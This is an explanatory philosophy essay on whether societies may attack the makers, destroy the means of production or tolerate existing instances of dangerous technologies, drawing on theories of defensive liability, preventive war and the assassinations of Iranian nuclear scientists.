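# Dangerous Technologies: Whether to Attack the Makers, Stop Production or Tolerate What Already Exists

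## What are the choices, and what terms are needed to compare them?

Some technologies, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, endanger people who neither make nor use them. In recent years many people have added advanced artificial intelligence to this list. When such a technology threatens a whole society, that society can act on the makers, the means of production or the existing instances. The makers are the people who research, design, fund or build the technology, though which of them count is disputed. The means of production are the factories, laboratories, materials and equipment needed to make more of it. The existing instances are the copies, devices, stocks or beings already made when someone considers acting.

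Philosophers treat these choices as part of the ethics of defensive harm, which covers when one person may hurt another to stop a danger, and of just war theory, which covers the same question for states. Both fields use a few precisely defined terms, which philosophers test on invented cases where the facts are stipulated.

### An invented technology

Suppose a country has 1,000 devices of a new type, which their owners find useful. Each device has a one-in-a-million chance every year of causing a catastrophe that kills a large part of the population, so the yearly risk from all 1,000 is about one in a thousand. Two factories together make 100 new devices a year. Only 200 specialists know how to build one. They do not want a catastrophe, and most of them think their critics exaggerate the risk. If nothing changes, in ten years the country will have 2,000 devices and twice the yearly risk.

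The options run roughly from mild to harsh:

| Option | What happens | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate everything | Owners keep their devices and the factories keep running | A risk that grows with each new device |
| Halt | The government stops production by law and enforces the stop | 1,000 devices, 200 specialists, two idle factories |
| Halt and removal | Officials also destroy, confiscate or retire the devices | 200 specialists, two idle factories |
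| Destroy the means of production | Someone wrecks both factories | 200 specialists, and 1,000 devices unless removal came first |
| Detain or disable the makers | The specialists lose their liberty or their ability to do this work | The devices, the factories, any written designs |
| Kill the makers | The specialists die | The devices, the factories, any written designs |

A halt to production leaves the makers unharmed and existing devices in place. A government that wants something between a halt and removal can use grandfathering, which exempts existing devices, or the people who already hold them, from the new ban.

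The order is only rough. Wrecking a locked and empty factory may injure nobody, while taking 1,000 devices from unwilling owners may injure several people. Harsher options also don't always protect the country better. Killing all 200 specialists would leave 1,000 devices running, with the same one-in-a-thousand yearly risk that would remain after an effective halt, and only removing the devices would reduce that risk.

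### Three meanings of "destroying the producers"

A call to destroy the producers of these devices could mean dissolving a firm, wrecking a plant or killing people.

When a court or legislature dissolves the firm, shareholders lose money and specialists lose their jobs, but nobody is killed or injured. Such losses can be fair even if nobody has done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) uses taxation as an example. People owe taxes because they have a duty to bear them, even if they have forfeited nothing. A government that dissolves the firm needs lawful authority and a fair reason for placing the burden on its shareholders and specialists.

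Wrecking the plant destroys property. The nearest parallel in the same entry is the demolition of houses to make way for a road, where the owners have a claim to compensation but may not use force to stop the demolition. A government could apply the same reasoning to the two factories and compensate their owners. The parallel is weaker for a private group or a foreign state, which acts without a government's public procedures, and it fails if a night watchman is inside the building, because the wrecking may kill him.

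Killing needs a different kind of justification. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* lists four possible grounds for intentionally killing a person: he deserves it, he has consented to it, he is liable to it, or his death is necessary to avert a much greater evil. The specialists have not consented, so most of the argument about attacking makers is over whether desert, liability or the greater evil justifies killing them.

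Under just war theory, we can't compare the choices by expected deaths alone. Thomas Hurka points out in *Proportionality and Necessity* that, on this theory, a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong if it lacks a just cause, such as resisting aggression or preventing genocide.

### Liability and desert

A person is liable to harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost the right not to be harmed for a particular defensive purpose. A specialist about to switch on a device she knows is faulty is probably liable to whatever modest force will stop her. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros summarizes McMahan's account of when a person is liable to be killed in four conditions: a threat would wrongfully harm someone, she is responsible for creating it, killing her is necessary to avert it, and killing her is a proportionate response.

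Desert depends on what a person has already done. She deserves harm when her past wrongdoing is itself a reason to inflict it, whatever the consequences. A specialist who hid a fault that killed people last year may deserve punishment even if punishing him would make nobody safer.

Liability and desert can differ in ordinary life. Suppose a driver glances at her phone and her car heads for a pedestrian. McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense*, holds that if killing her were the only way to save the pedestrian, she would be liable to death, though she certainly does not deserve it. He also gives the reverse case, in which someone attempts murder and a blow that knocks him unconscious would be enough to stop him. The attacker is liable only to the blow, though he may deserve much worse. This second case marks a change of view, since McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive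 Killing*, still held that anyone who deserves a harm is also liable to it.

This distinction matters for the 200 specialists because their good intentions may mean they don't deserve harm, yet leave open whether they are liable to force. Philosophers strongly disagree about how responsible for a danger a person must be to become liable, and McMahan's answer is among the stricter ones for people who take risks in good faith.

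Liability also depends on what the harm would achieve. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan imagines a murderer who has strapped himself to a lever that steers a trolley towards his victim. She can send one agonising electric shock down the track, but he cannot let go, so the shock cannot save her. Setting aside what the murderer may deserve, any deterrent effect and the victim's dignity, McMahan concludes that the man is not liable to the shock. On this account, liability determines who should bear a harm that somebody must bear, so it does not apply where the harm would prevent nothing.

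By that standard, a retired specialist whose devices now run without her is not liable to be killed to prevent the catastrophe, however reckless her career was, because killing her would not lower the risk from any of the devices. The same reasoning is relevant to a working specialist whose colleagues would take over her tasks. Replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if a given maker stopped, therefore affects both whether she is liable and whether attacking her would be prudent.

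Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a gunman who chases his victim to a cliff edge, where she has both a gun and a parachute. McMahan's side holds that the gunman is not liable to be shot, since the victim can jump. Externalists hold that a person's liability depends on his own conduct, whatever other options the victim has. If the gunman is not liable, he seems to gain a right to shoot back at a victim who fires when she could have jumped. If he is liable, it is hard to explain why shooting him needlessly wrongs him. But externalists can agree that the victim ought to jump, because liability is different from permissibility, a distinction Jonathan Quong also insists on. On either view, killing a specialist is wrong when stopping production would work as well, though the two sides disagree about whether it wrongs her.

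### Necessity

An action meets the requirement of necessity if nothing less harmful would avert the danger about as well. If locking the factory gates would stop production as surely as killing the 200 specialists, killing them is unnecessary.

"About as well" allows some loss of effectiveness. On an older reading of the rule, a defender had to choose the least harmful of the means most likely to succeed. McMahan's counterexample in *The Limits of Self-Defense* involves ten culpable attackers who are about to kill 100 innocent people. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 percent chance of saving everyone, or kill one attacker in a way that is certain to work but also kills two bystanders. The certain method kills three people rather than ten, but McMahan thinks the rescuer must accept the 1 percent risk and spare the bystanders. He reads necessity as requiring the best trade-off between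 harm prevented and harm caused, with harm to people who are not liable counting for more. Liability does not always decide the matter, since he also thinks a victim should give a bystander a painful bruise if the alternative is to kill her would-be murderer.

A halt to production can make killing the makers unnecessary even if the halt might fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which killing an attacker would save the victim with a probability of 0.9. Killing him still seems necessary if breaking his arm would save her with a probability of only 0.1, but perhaps not if that probability is 0.7. No formula gives the probability at which killing stops being necessary.

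The milder means must also be available to the person choosing. A government with inspectors and police can halt production, while a private citizen can campaign for a halt but not impose one. Campaigning must therefore count among her alternatives.

### Proportionality and the lesser evil

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive relative to the harm averted. McMahan divides this requirement in two because harming a person who has made herself liable to be harmed needs a different justification from harming a bystander.

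Narrow proportionality limits what defenders may do to someone who is liable. His example is a person about to give someone a vicious pinch. If only killing him would prevent it, the victim has to put up with the pinch. Likewise, killing a specialist to delay one device by an afternoon would far exceed any harm she could be liable to. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable, such as the watchman in the factory. His death would be widely proportionate only if wrecking the plant averted something far worse.

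A lesser-evil justification is the claim that harming people who are not liable is permitted because the harm averted is far greater. An official who locks up a blameless trainee for a week, because nothing else will stop a fatal start-up, is relying on one. The trainee keeps her right to liberty; the emergency overrides it, and most people would say that the official owes her compensation. The gap between the two harms has to be large. Saving slightly more than one destroys is not enough, and McMahan asks for a wider margin when the deaths are the means of averting the danger than when they are a side effect. (In that essay he calls this a justification of necessity, a label best avoided, since necessity already names the comparison between means.)

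Liability and lesser-evil justifications can also combine. Suppose a specialist's share of responsibility makes her liable to a month's detention, but only a year's detention will prevent the danger. Her liability justifies the first month, and the other eleven need a separate lesser-evil justification.

In punishment, proportionality compares the penalty with the wrong already done, whereas in defence it compares the harm the defender will cause with the harm she will prevent. If a device had killed 10,000 people last year, those deaths would be evidence about next year's risk, but they would not in themselves increase the harm that defenders may inflict.

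### Pre-emptive and preventive force

Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force is used against a danger that may arise later. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, distinguishes the two by imminence. If an operator is starting a visibly failing device, seizing the controls is pre-emptive. Killing specialists because they may build a device next year that could one day fail is preventive. Randall Dipert, in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats preventive war as part of a broader class he calls anticipatory.

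The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Larry Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, observes that all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to stop, and complains that almost nobody writing on the subject asks how probable that act has to be to justify it. The 1,000 devices are a hard case because they are running now, so the risk is present, but a catastrophe on any given day is extremely unlikely. Force used to stop devices that nobody has built yet is more clearly preventive.

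### Against doing nothing, and against the best milder option

McMahan judges whether an option is proportionate by comparing it with doing nothing about the danger, and whether it is necessary by comparing it with other ways of averting the same danger. If an option is proportionate but unnecessary, there is a better way to avert the danger. If even the mildest effective option is disproportionate, people have to live with the danger.

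"Doing nothing" needs a definition, because a government that does not act against the devices will do something else. One proposal takes as the baseline whatever the state would most probably have done instead. McMahan objects that a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could then call almost any war proportionate. Hurka's baseline is the least beneficial course that morality permits. McMahan finds that arbitrary too, because unrelated benefits would then count in favour of a war. He prefers to weigh only the harms that the defensive act causes against those it prevents. On that approach, the baseline for the invented country is toleration, with 1,000 devices, 100 more each year, and a risk that starts at one in a thousand and rises.

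The same test can be used to compare harsh options with milder ones. McMahan suggests treating the less harmful option as if it were already going to happen, then asking whether the extra harm of the harsher one is proportionate to the extra protection it brings. A victim who can stop a murderer without harming him, but would be bruised in the process, may kill him only if killing is a proportionate way to avoid a bruise, which it is not. McMahan admits that comparing options in pairs has a weakness, since A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. It is safer to compare each harsh option directly with the best milder one.

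Killing the 200 specialists must therefore be justified against both toleration and a halt with removal. Compared with toleration, it would prevent the risk from every device they would otherwise have built, but not the risk from the 1,000 already running. Compared with a halt with removal, it would prevent only the chance that some specialists rebuild in secret and escape detection, and preventing that smaller risk would have to justify 200 deaths.

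## Can force be justified before the danger arrives?

A technology's makers usually do their work years before it harms anyone. In the invented country, somebody studied the principle behind the devices, somebody decided to build them, and factories started production before any owner switched one on. Real programmes can be just as slow. Garren (2016) points out in *Science Under the Gun* that Iran was still several years from being able to make a bomb when assassins killed Iranian nuclear scientists in the years up to January 2012.

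Using force early to stop a technology therefore means harming people to avert a danger that may never arrive. The evidence improves as the danger gets closer, but by then the devices may run without their makers.

### The *Caroline* and Walzer's looser test

In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call this the Caroline standard, and Garren uses it to judge the killing of the Iranian scientists. He finds only the possibility of a distant harm, which he thinks is not enough to justify war or any lesser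 use of force.

The United Nations Charter looks stricter still, since it allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 2006, McMahan reported that lawyers disagreed about whether even an imminent attack was enough to justify force, but agreed that preventive war was illegal. Force against an imminent attack and preventive war differ in degree. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force in international law, places early uses of force on a continuum, from cases where a state is virtually certain who will attack it, when and where, to cases where it has no such certainty.

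The political theorist Michael Walzer found the Caroline standard too narrow. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he lets a state strike first if its enemy has shown an intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly raise the risk. The state doesn't have to know when the attack will come. But the intent and the preparation must already exist, so Walzer still rejects preventive war against a rival that is merely growing stronger.

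A programme to build a weapon for use against a particular country could meet all three of Walzer's conditions. The invented devices never would, even if a catastrophe were a day away, because the specialists don't want to injure anybody. Walzer's test is designed for enemies, so it fits badly where the danger is an accident.

### A last chance instead of a close danger

McMahan suggests that imminence matters mainly as evidence that force is necessary. If an attack is about to happen, the threat is probably real, and there is probably no time for anything milder than force. But imminence can be poor evidence of necessity. A man who is already attacking may repent or collapse with a kidney stone, while a later danger may be more probable and harder to escape.

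McMahan imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in about a week. Her enemy tells her that he will kill her while she is helpless, and she finds a detailed plan in his diary. He persuades the police that she is delusional, she cannot hire a bodyguard, and only one hospital can keep her alive. The attack is not imminent, but if she waits until it is, she will be unable to move. McMahan thinks it is permissible for her to kill him now, because this is her last chance to save herself.

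McMahan applies the same reasoning to Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had plenty of oil and little need for nuclear electricity, and an official newspaper in Baghdad had written that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". The reactor was about to start operating, and bombing it after that would have released radioactive material. He sees a very strong case that the raid was legitimate, partly because he believes it caused no casualties, though other accounts report that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died.

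Domestic law nevertheless requires a threat to be imminent, and McMahan gives two reasons for this. People who have time can go to the police, and a would-be attacker may change his mind. In the hospital case, the police have failed for reasons unrelated to time. States have no police to call, so they have more need to protect themselves, but for the same reason nobody can check their claims before they act.

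Waiting also gives a state more information about a threat. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, observe that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, though by 1939 Germany had become harder to stop. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, stresses instead that an early attack may start a war that would otherwise never have happened. Even preparations already under way are hard to interpret. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces just to warn off the Soviet Union, but Shue thinks Soviet leaders could easily have taken this for the start of an attack. He thinks mistakes are far more likely when a threat is not yet imminent.

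The last-chance argument is sound only if "last chance" means the last opportunity to use anything that would work, not just the last opportunity to use force easily. If inspectors could still close the two factories next year, this year is not the last chance, even if killing the specialists would be easier now than later.

### What rule should states follow?

Much of the modern debate dates from September 2002, when the American government said it would act against threats even if unsure when and where an attack would come. It invaded Iraq the following March. Using force because it is the last chance to stop a threat may be right in a single case and still be a bad rule for governments willing to act with that much uncertainty.

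In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) judges a rule by what would happen if states mostly obeyed it, and rejects any general permission for preventive war. States constantly develop weapons, form alliances and move troops, and a general permission would turn these ordinary decisions into grounds for war. Leaders would have to assess threats that reasonable people disagree about, at moments when few people judge well. Afterwards, nobody could know whether the feared attack would have come. Luban adds that dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, but he thinks the other objections are stronger because they hold even if everyone is honest.

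Luban does make an exception for rogue states that pose a serious threat. His model is Nazi Germany, where Hitler had preached aggression for years and was visibly rearming. Only the threatened country may act, and the danger must be to its people and homeland, not to its standard of living. He also excludes threats that don't come from the target's deliberate actions. His exception could therefore cover a regime building a weapon to use on its neighbour, but apparently not specialists whose devices might fail by accident.

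Buchanan and Keohane would allow preventive force but leave the decision to an institution. A state that wanted to attack would have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body review the attack afterwards. If the reviewers found its claims false or its force disproportionate, it would face sanctions. States that had wrongly opposed action could also face sanctions. If the Council blocked an attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar checks. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest placing assets in escrow beforehand, so that a powerful country couldn't refuse to pay compensation.

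A review of this kind could establish whether a weapons programme had existed, but would have much more trouble establishing whether the programme would have led to an attack, a question Luban thinks nobody can answer.

In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan accepted most of the scholar's proposals for new laws and institutions, but objected that an attack must fall on people who have done something to make themselves liable to it. That objection would remain even if the prediction of danger were correct and the attack properly authorised.

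The difficulty is clearest in the case of a five-year-old with a rare combination of genes. More than 99 percent of people who have it become serial killers, even with the best treatment. McMahan accepts that society might be permitted to lock the child away for life, but only with a lesser-evil justification, since the child has done nothing. In later work on liability, he doubts that such a justification would often support a preventive war, because the war's harms are nearly certain and the harms it might avert are speculative. To justify the war, the averted harm would have to be close to apocalyptic.

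The patient's enemy is different because he has made a plan. McMahan thinks that intending to kill, or even seriously considering it, can make someone liable. If a man's deliberations raise his victim's risk of murder from almost nothing to 10 percent, and this is the only moment to stop him, McMahan would make him bear the harm, because he created the risk. McMahan admits that this hardly matters in practice, because nobody can observe a bare intention and there are usually milder ways to prevent a murder.

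### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider attack that killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and other senior figures. In *The ethical failure of preventive striking on Iranian civilians*, Linderoth (2026) argues that these attacks failed the tests of last resort, proportionality and discrimination between soldiers and civilians.

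Her point about last resort is the most relevant to prevention. Negotiations were going on both times, and a state that is still negotiating has to explain why force is its last resort. It could argue that the other side is using the talks to gain time, but it would need evidence.

She is less persuasive on proportionality. She compares force with the offence it answers, so a preventive strike fails her test because there has been no offence. But that is the test for punishment, and a preventive strike could pass the test for defence if the danger were large and probable enough. On discrimination, she cites a strike on a girls' school near a military base in Minab, and early estimates of about 200 deaths across Iran, some 150 of them reportedly children. Those deaths would need a lesser-evil justification whatever Iran's rulers had done.

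*Killing Iran's Rulers Is Just, But Not Necessarily Justified* (2026), an opinion piece for Eurasia Review, argues that Iran's rulers had violated the rights of Iranians and so lost their own right not to be killed. It cites local health officials' estimate that the regime may have killed more than 30,000 people during recent protests. It adds that killing the rulers might still have been unjustified if it destabilised the region or encouraged other countries to use force. The piece compares this to shooting a mugger whose family will murder dozens of innocent people in revenge.

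The piece relies on wrongs that Iran's rulers were already committing, so it doesn't have to defend preventive force. The same argument wouldn't apply to a nuclear scientist who had no part in the repression. He could be liable to attack only because of his work on the weapon.

### Dangerous knowledge and mutual fear

If the best time to stop a technology is before anyone has built it, the obvious targets are the people who know how to build it. John Bolton, a senior American official, gave grounds for this worry in 2003 when he told the Associated Press that whether Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction wasn't really the issue, and pointed to the "coterie" of scientists that Saddam Hussein had kept. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. Garren asks why a state that may kill such scientists without an imminent threat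 may not also kill the drivers who deliver materials, or students who plan to enter the field.

McMahan's account of liability answers most of this objection. Knowledge may make someone dangerous, but having it is not a wrongful choice. McMahan similarly argues that secondary-school pupils in a country with universal conscription are not liable to attack, even though they may later fight in an unjust war. Garren's students are in a similar position. The objection therefore defeats a rule that permits force only because it is the last chance to prevent the danger, but not a rule that also requires the targets to be liable. It applies again if a government claims that the danger is extreme enough to justify harming people who are not liable, an argument philosophers call supreme emergency.

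The other objection comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War. Suppose that a country suffers 100 units of harm if its rival strikes first, 30 if it strikes first itself, and none if there is peace. Waiting is better as long as the chance of the rival striking is below 30 percent. If states rarely strike first, both countries might put that chance at 5 percent and wait. If a new doctrine lets either side attack on suspicion, each knows that the other is making the same calculation. If that raises both estimates to 40 percent, each would do better by attacking, although neither wanted a war.

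Luban uses this reasoning against a general doctrine of prevention, and Shue thinks the objection is more serious than Luban allows. It doesn't apply to an enemy Shue calls predatory, who will attack whatever anyone else does, because threatening him gives him no new reason to attack. But the threat has to be precise, because any other government that fears it may be next gains a reason to strike first.

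### From research to deployment

If two rival countries could each turn the invented devices into weapons, both objections would apply fully while their specialists were only doing research. The work might have peaceful uses, nobody would have decided to build anything, and each country would employ people whom the other could call a threat. Garren would let governments monitor, but not kill, a biologist studying a lethal disease that someone could quickly turn into a weapon. A government would also struggle to claim that this was its last chance, since it could still act against the factories once they existed. A design that anyone could copy cheaply would be a harder case, because there might be no later stage at which to stop it. Even then, force could be necessary only if secrecy rules and limits on funding were inadequate.

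Leaders who decide to build a weapon raise the risk, and McMahan's account gives some grounds for holding them liable if they plan a wrongful attack. But a state may build a weapon only to deter others. The decision is also easy to hide, and Luban notes that leaders may not know what they will intend a few years later. Attackers are therefore especially likely to misjudge a country at this stage, and a rival that expects such a mistake may attack first.

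Outsiders can observe more once production begins. They can also attack something other than people, as at Osirak, so the objection about dangerous knowledge is much weaker unless they attack the workforce. But mutual fear may be at its worst at this stage. If both countries are months from a usable weapon, each knows that both are running out of time to stop the other.

The Caroline standard is likely to be met only after deployment, when someone is about to use a weapon or a device is about to fail. By then, killing the makers would usually achieve little. Force against makers is most useful early, when the evidence is weakest and the most alternatives remain.

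### Makers and soldiers who have not yet fought

Walzer objects that preventive war kills soldiers who are doing nothing threatening. Soldiers in barracks may know nothing of their leaders' plans, and some will leave the army before any war begins. In 2006 McMahan thought that most of them had little or no liability. But he later argued that if a government is about to order an unjust attack, its soldiers can be liable beforehand, provided that they chose to join and would obey the order. They knew when they joined that governments sometimes fight unjust wars and that soldiers rarely refuse.

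Makers differ from soldiers who have not yet fought because makers are already contributing to the danger. A soldier must still choose to fight before he threatens anyone, but a weapon designer may have no further choice to make, since others can use her design after she retires. If she knows that her government plans a wrongful attack and she helps prepare it, she resembles the officers planning the attack more than the soldiers awaiting orders. However, someone else must still decide to use the weapon, whereas the soldier would do the killing himself.

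Under McMahan's condition that a soldier would actually obey, one who would have refused to fight is not liable, even if his attackers had every reason to expect him to fight. Likewise, if a government would never have used its weapon, or the weapon would never have worked, the designer has not contributed to a wrongful threat, and killing her wrongs her. McMahan allows that soldiers who would have refused may have less to complain about, since they made the fear reasonable by joining. That might also be true of a scientist who chose to work on weapons, but it is much less plausible for one doing civilian research.

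The 200 specialists in the invented country fit neither comparison well. They are already adding to the risk with every device they help to build, which soldiers in barracks are not. But they neither intend nor expect harm, unlike officers planning an attack, so the case for their liability would have to depend on the risk they knowingly create.

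## Are the makers responsible enough to lose their protection from harm?

Suppose one of the 1,000 devices will fail tonight, and the only way to prevent the catastrophe is to kill the specialist who built it and is now running it. She has followed every safety rule, and the failure is bad luck. Whether she is liable to be killed depends on which account of liability is right, and the accounts disagree even more about makers who are less directly connected to the danger.

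### Rights, fault and responsibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson's article *Self-Defense* (1991) gives the harshest answer. As McMahan explains her view, a person loses her right not to be killed if she will otherwise violate someone else's, whatever she intends or knows. In one of her cases, a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards someone lying below, who will cushion his fall and die. The fat man has done nothing, yet Thomson thinks the person below may kill him. On this view the specialist is liable, and so is a cleaner someone shoves against the starting switch. Critics reply that a falling boulder cannot violate anyone's rights, because it cannot have duties, and that a falling man has no more control than a boulder over where he lands.

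Fewer makers are liable to be harmed on culpability accounts, because these require fault, such as malice, recklessness or negligence. The careful specialist is therefore not liable. A colleague who faked a safety test would be liable, and on the broader version of this account he would remain so after leaving the firm, as long as harming him would still avert the danger.

These accounts have trouble with a villain who pulls the trigger of a gun that he wrongly believes is loaded. He is clearly at fault and seems liable to be killed, but he threatens nobody. If fault without a threat is enough for liability, McMahan can find no principled way to exclude unpunished murderers, or even people who are merely nasty. It also becomes unclear what purpose the killing must serve. McMahan concludes that to be liable, a person must have caused a threat, which rules out killing a malicious but incompetent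 scientist simply because her death would be useful.

McMahan's own responsibility account does not require fault for liability. A person is liable if they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat through an act that is not in fact justified. His example is a driver who maintains his car and drives alertly. A freak malfunction sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks the driver is liable because he chose, for his own purposes, to do something he knew carried a tiny risk to others. The specialist made a similar choice.

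He admits that this is only a slight moral difference between driver and pedestrian. It decides who should bear the harm because they cannot share a death. If the pedestrian could save both of them by accepting a minor injury, she might have to do so. Similarly, the people near the failing device might have to spare the specialist if they could escape with only bruises.

McMahan's requirement of an actual threat has the strange result that most makers of a technology that rarely fails are probably not liable. He imagines two careful drivers who take the same risk, and he thinks only the one who loses control and endangers the other is liable. The chance that any device in the invented country fails during the next ten years is about 1.5 percent, so most of the specialists will probably never be responsible for an actual threat, and nobody can identify the exceptions in advance. Killing all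 200 would almost certainly kill many people who are not liable.

Someone could reply that exposing people to a risk already wrongs them, as in McMahan's case of the man who considers murder. But the specialists, unlike that man, are not considering doing wrong. If they are liable merely for creating a small risk, it is more plausible that they are liable to lose their licences than to be killed.

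### How much should slight responsibility cost?

*Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (Bazargan, 2014) uses the case of a "mistaken resident" to test whether a person who makes a reasonable mistake can be liable to be killed. A serial killer is on the loose in a town, and his innocent twin, whom nobody knows about, knocks on a resident's door to ask for directions. The resident has been harassed before and answers the door armed. She mistakes the twin for the killer and is about to shoot him.

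In *The Moral Responsibility Account of Liability to Defensive Killing*, Otsuka (2013) argues that she can. In his example, you hold out your hand to a foreign dignitary who is used to threats on her life. Someone secretly projects a hologram of a pistol onto your hand, and she draws a real pistol. Otsuka thinks you may kill her, since she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware of what they will do. He thinks you may not kill someone a tornado hurls at you, because that person is morally no different from a bystander. The cleaner whom somebody shoves against the switch would keep her protection on his view, but not on Thomson's.

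Bazargan agrees that the resident bears some responsibility but thinks death is too severe a harm for so little responsibility. He proposes that the most harm a person can be liable to is the harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of responsibility. If the resident is 5 percent responsible for a threatened death, she is liable only to as much harm as someone fully responsible for a much smaller threatened harm, such as a broken wrist.

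He still thinks a rescuer may kill her if nothing else will save the twin. The justification is that her death is the lesser evil, because she bears some responsibility for the situation and the twin bears none. Bazargan gives less weight to harm that falls on the partly responsible person, which narrows the margin that a lesser-evil justification normally requires.

Under this justification, the rescuer infringes the resident's rights, so he owes her estate compensation, and she may be permitted to defend herself against him. The justification also limits how many such people he may kill. Suppose several careful drivers independently lose control and head for the same pedestrian. If each driver is fully liable, it seems the pedestrian may kill them all, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. McMahan replies that each death involves some remaining injustice, and that these injustices add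 up. Bazargan objects that McMahan cannot say this, because killing a fully liable person does her no injustice.

A technology that could cause a catastrophe is different, because Bazargan's formula multiplies responsibility by the size of the harm. In his example, a woman carefully transports explosive materials, an accident threatens 20 people, and she is 5 percent responsible. Five percent of 20 deaths is one death, so she is liable to be killed. If the failing device would kill ten million people, a specialist who was 5 percent responsible would have a share of half a million deaths. Bazargan reports that David Rodin and Kimberly Ferzan find it implausible that a careful driver forfeits her life after doing everything that morality could fairly ask. They might object just as strongly here, but anyone who accepts the formula must accept that even slight responsibility can make someone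 liable to be killed when the potential harm is vast.

The formula covers harms that will happen unless someone intervenes. Extending it to risks makes the result depend on details that seem morally unimportant. A device with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing ten million people causes ten expected deaths a year. The 200 specialists build 100 devices a year, or half a device each, so a year of one specialist's work adds five expected deaths for every year the devices run. Her five percent share is a quarter of a death if they run for one year and five deaths if they run for 20. On these numbers, whether she is liable to be killed depends on how long her customers keep their devices.

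### From careful drivers to weapons scientists

Somebody usually intends the harm a weapon does, even if the scientist does not. In *Assassination*, Meisels (2014) considers whether scientists can lose their protection for this reason, using the example of the five scientists from Iran's nuclear programme who had died in mysterious circumstances since 2007.

She begins with the case for protecting scientists. They are legally civilians, so laws against murder and treacherous killing protect them, and in wartime civilian immunity does too. There are also strong moral arguments against assassination as a policy. Nuclear scientists take at most an indirect part in fighting, and they cannot defend themselves.

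Meisels then turns to munitions workers, who are not fully protected from attack under just war theory or even international law. Walzer, for example, would let an army attack them in their factory, but not at home, because they make what soldiers need to fight and not just what they need to live. If workers who assemble bombs are not fully protected, it is hard to see why the scientists who designed those bombs should be protected more.

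Finally, she uses theories that extend part of a soldier's status to civilians who pose unjust threats or are responsible for them. She concludes that weapons scientists may in some cases be morally liable to direct attack. They may also be legally exposed to proportionate collateral damage, meaning unintended harm from an attack on something else.

The comparison with munitions workers supports only part of this conclusion. Walzer holds that those workers are open to attack because of what they are doing at the time, so he permits attacks on them only while they are at work in the factory. Assassins killed one of the Iranian scientists on his way to work. To justify that killing, Meisels needs the last step of the argument, which requires evidence that the scientist was responsible for an unjust threat.

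Garren accepts that a civilian who is building a bomb during a war may lose her immunity from attack while she works on it, if the bomb is meant for use against the enemy and is likely to be used. But when the Iranian scientists were killed, nobody knew whether they were building a bomb or whether Iran would use one. Working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, does not prove that someone intends to build a weapon.

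Garren also considers killing scientists to frighten their colleagues. He asks why, if fear is the aim, we should not kill the scientists' spouses and children when that would work better. McMahan's account rules out killing the families because they have not created the threat. By the same reasoning, the effect on colleagues is a poor substitute for evidence of the scientist's own responsibility.

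When Israel killed Iranian scientists in June 2025, it gave the kind of reason Meisels requires. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) quotes the Israeli military's claim that all of them were "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons". If the claim is true, they made a large contribution, but one would still have to show that Iran was likely to use the weapons wrongfully and that the scientists could have known this.

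### Guns, food and taxes

If people lose their protection from harm by contributing to an unjust threat, far more people than weapons scientists could lose it. Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, examines civilians who supply an army. Soldiers need food, shelter, protective clothing and medical care as well as weapons, and could not fight without them. According to the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2020), philosophers who want to protect most civilians may appeal to the size of a contribution, whether it is distinctively military, or its place in the causal chain.

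Fabre requires a contribution to be causally significant in its own right, so taking part in a wrongful project is not enough. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, reads her as protecting contributing civilians for reasons that could vary from case to case. Most wars have both just and unjust aims, and civilians usually cannot know which of these their work will serve. A baker who supplies an army has that excuse, but the designer of a weapon for one planned massacre may not.

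Bazargan thinks that scientists and engineers who contribute to an unjust war can be liable to be killed, provided that they could recognise the wrong and that killing them is necessary to avert the danger their work poses to innocent people. Influential supporters of the war may be just as responsible, but he thinks killing them would probably help their cause.

Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, doubts that McMahan's account can correctly separate people who are liable to be killed from those who are not. Many soldiers contribute very little to a war. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, and few of the crew directly threaten anyone. If such slight contributions make soldiers liable, then civilians who pay taxes, vote for the war or once taught mathematics to a future gunner should be liable too. Requiring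 more responsibility for liability would protect these civilians, but also many soldiers. An army cannot check each enemy's responsibility before firing, so a strict requirement would make even a just war almost impossible to fight.

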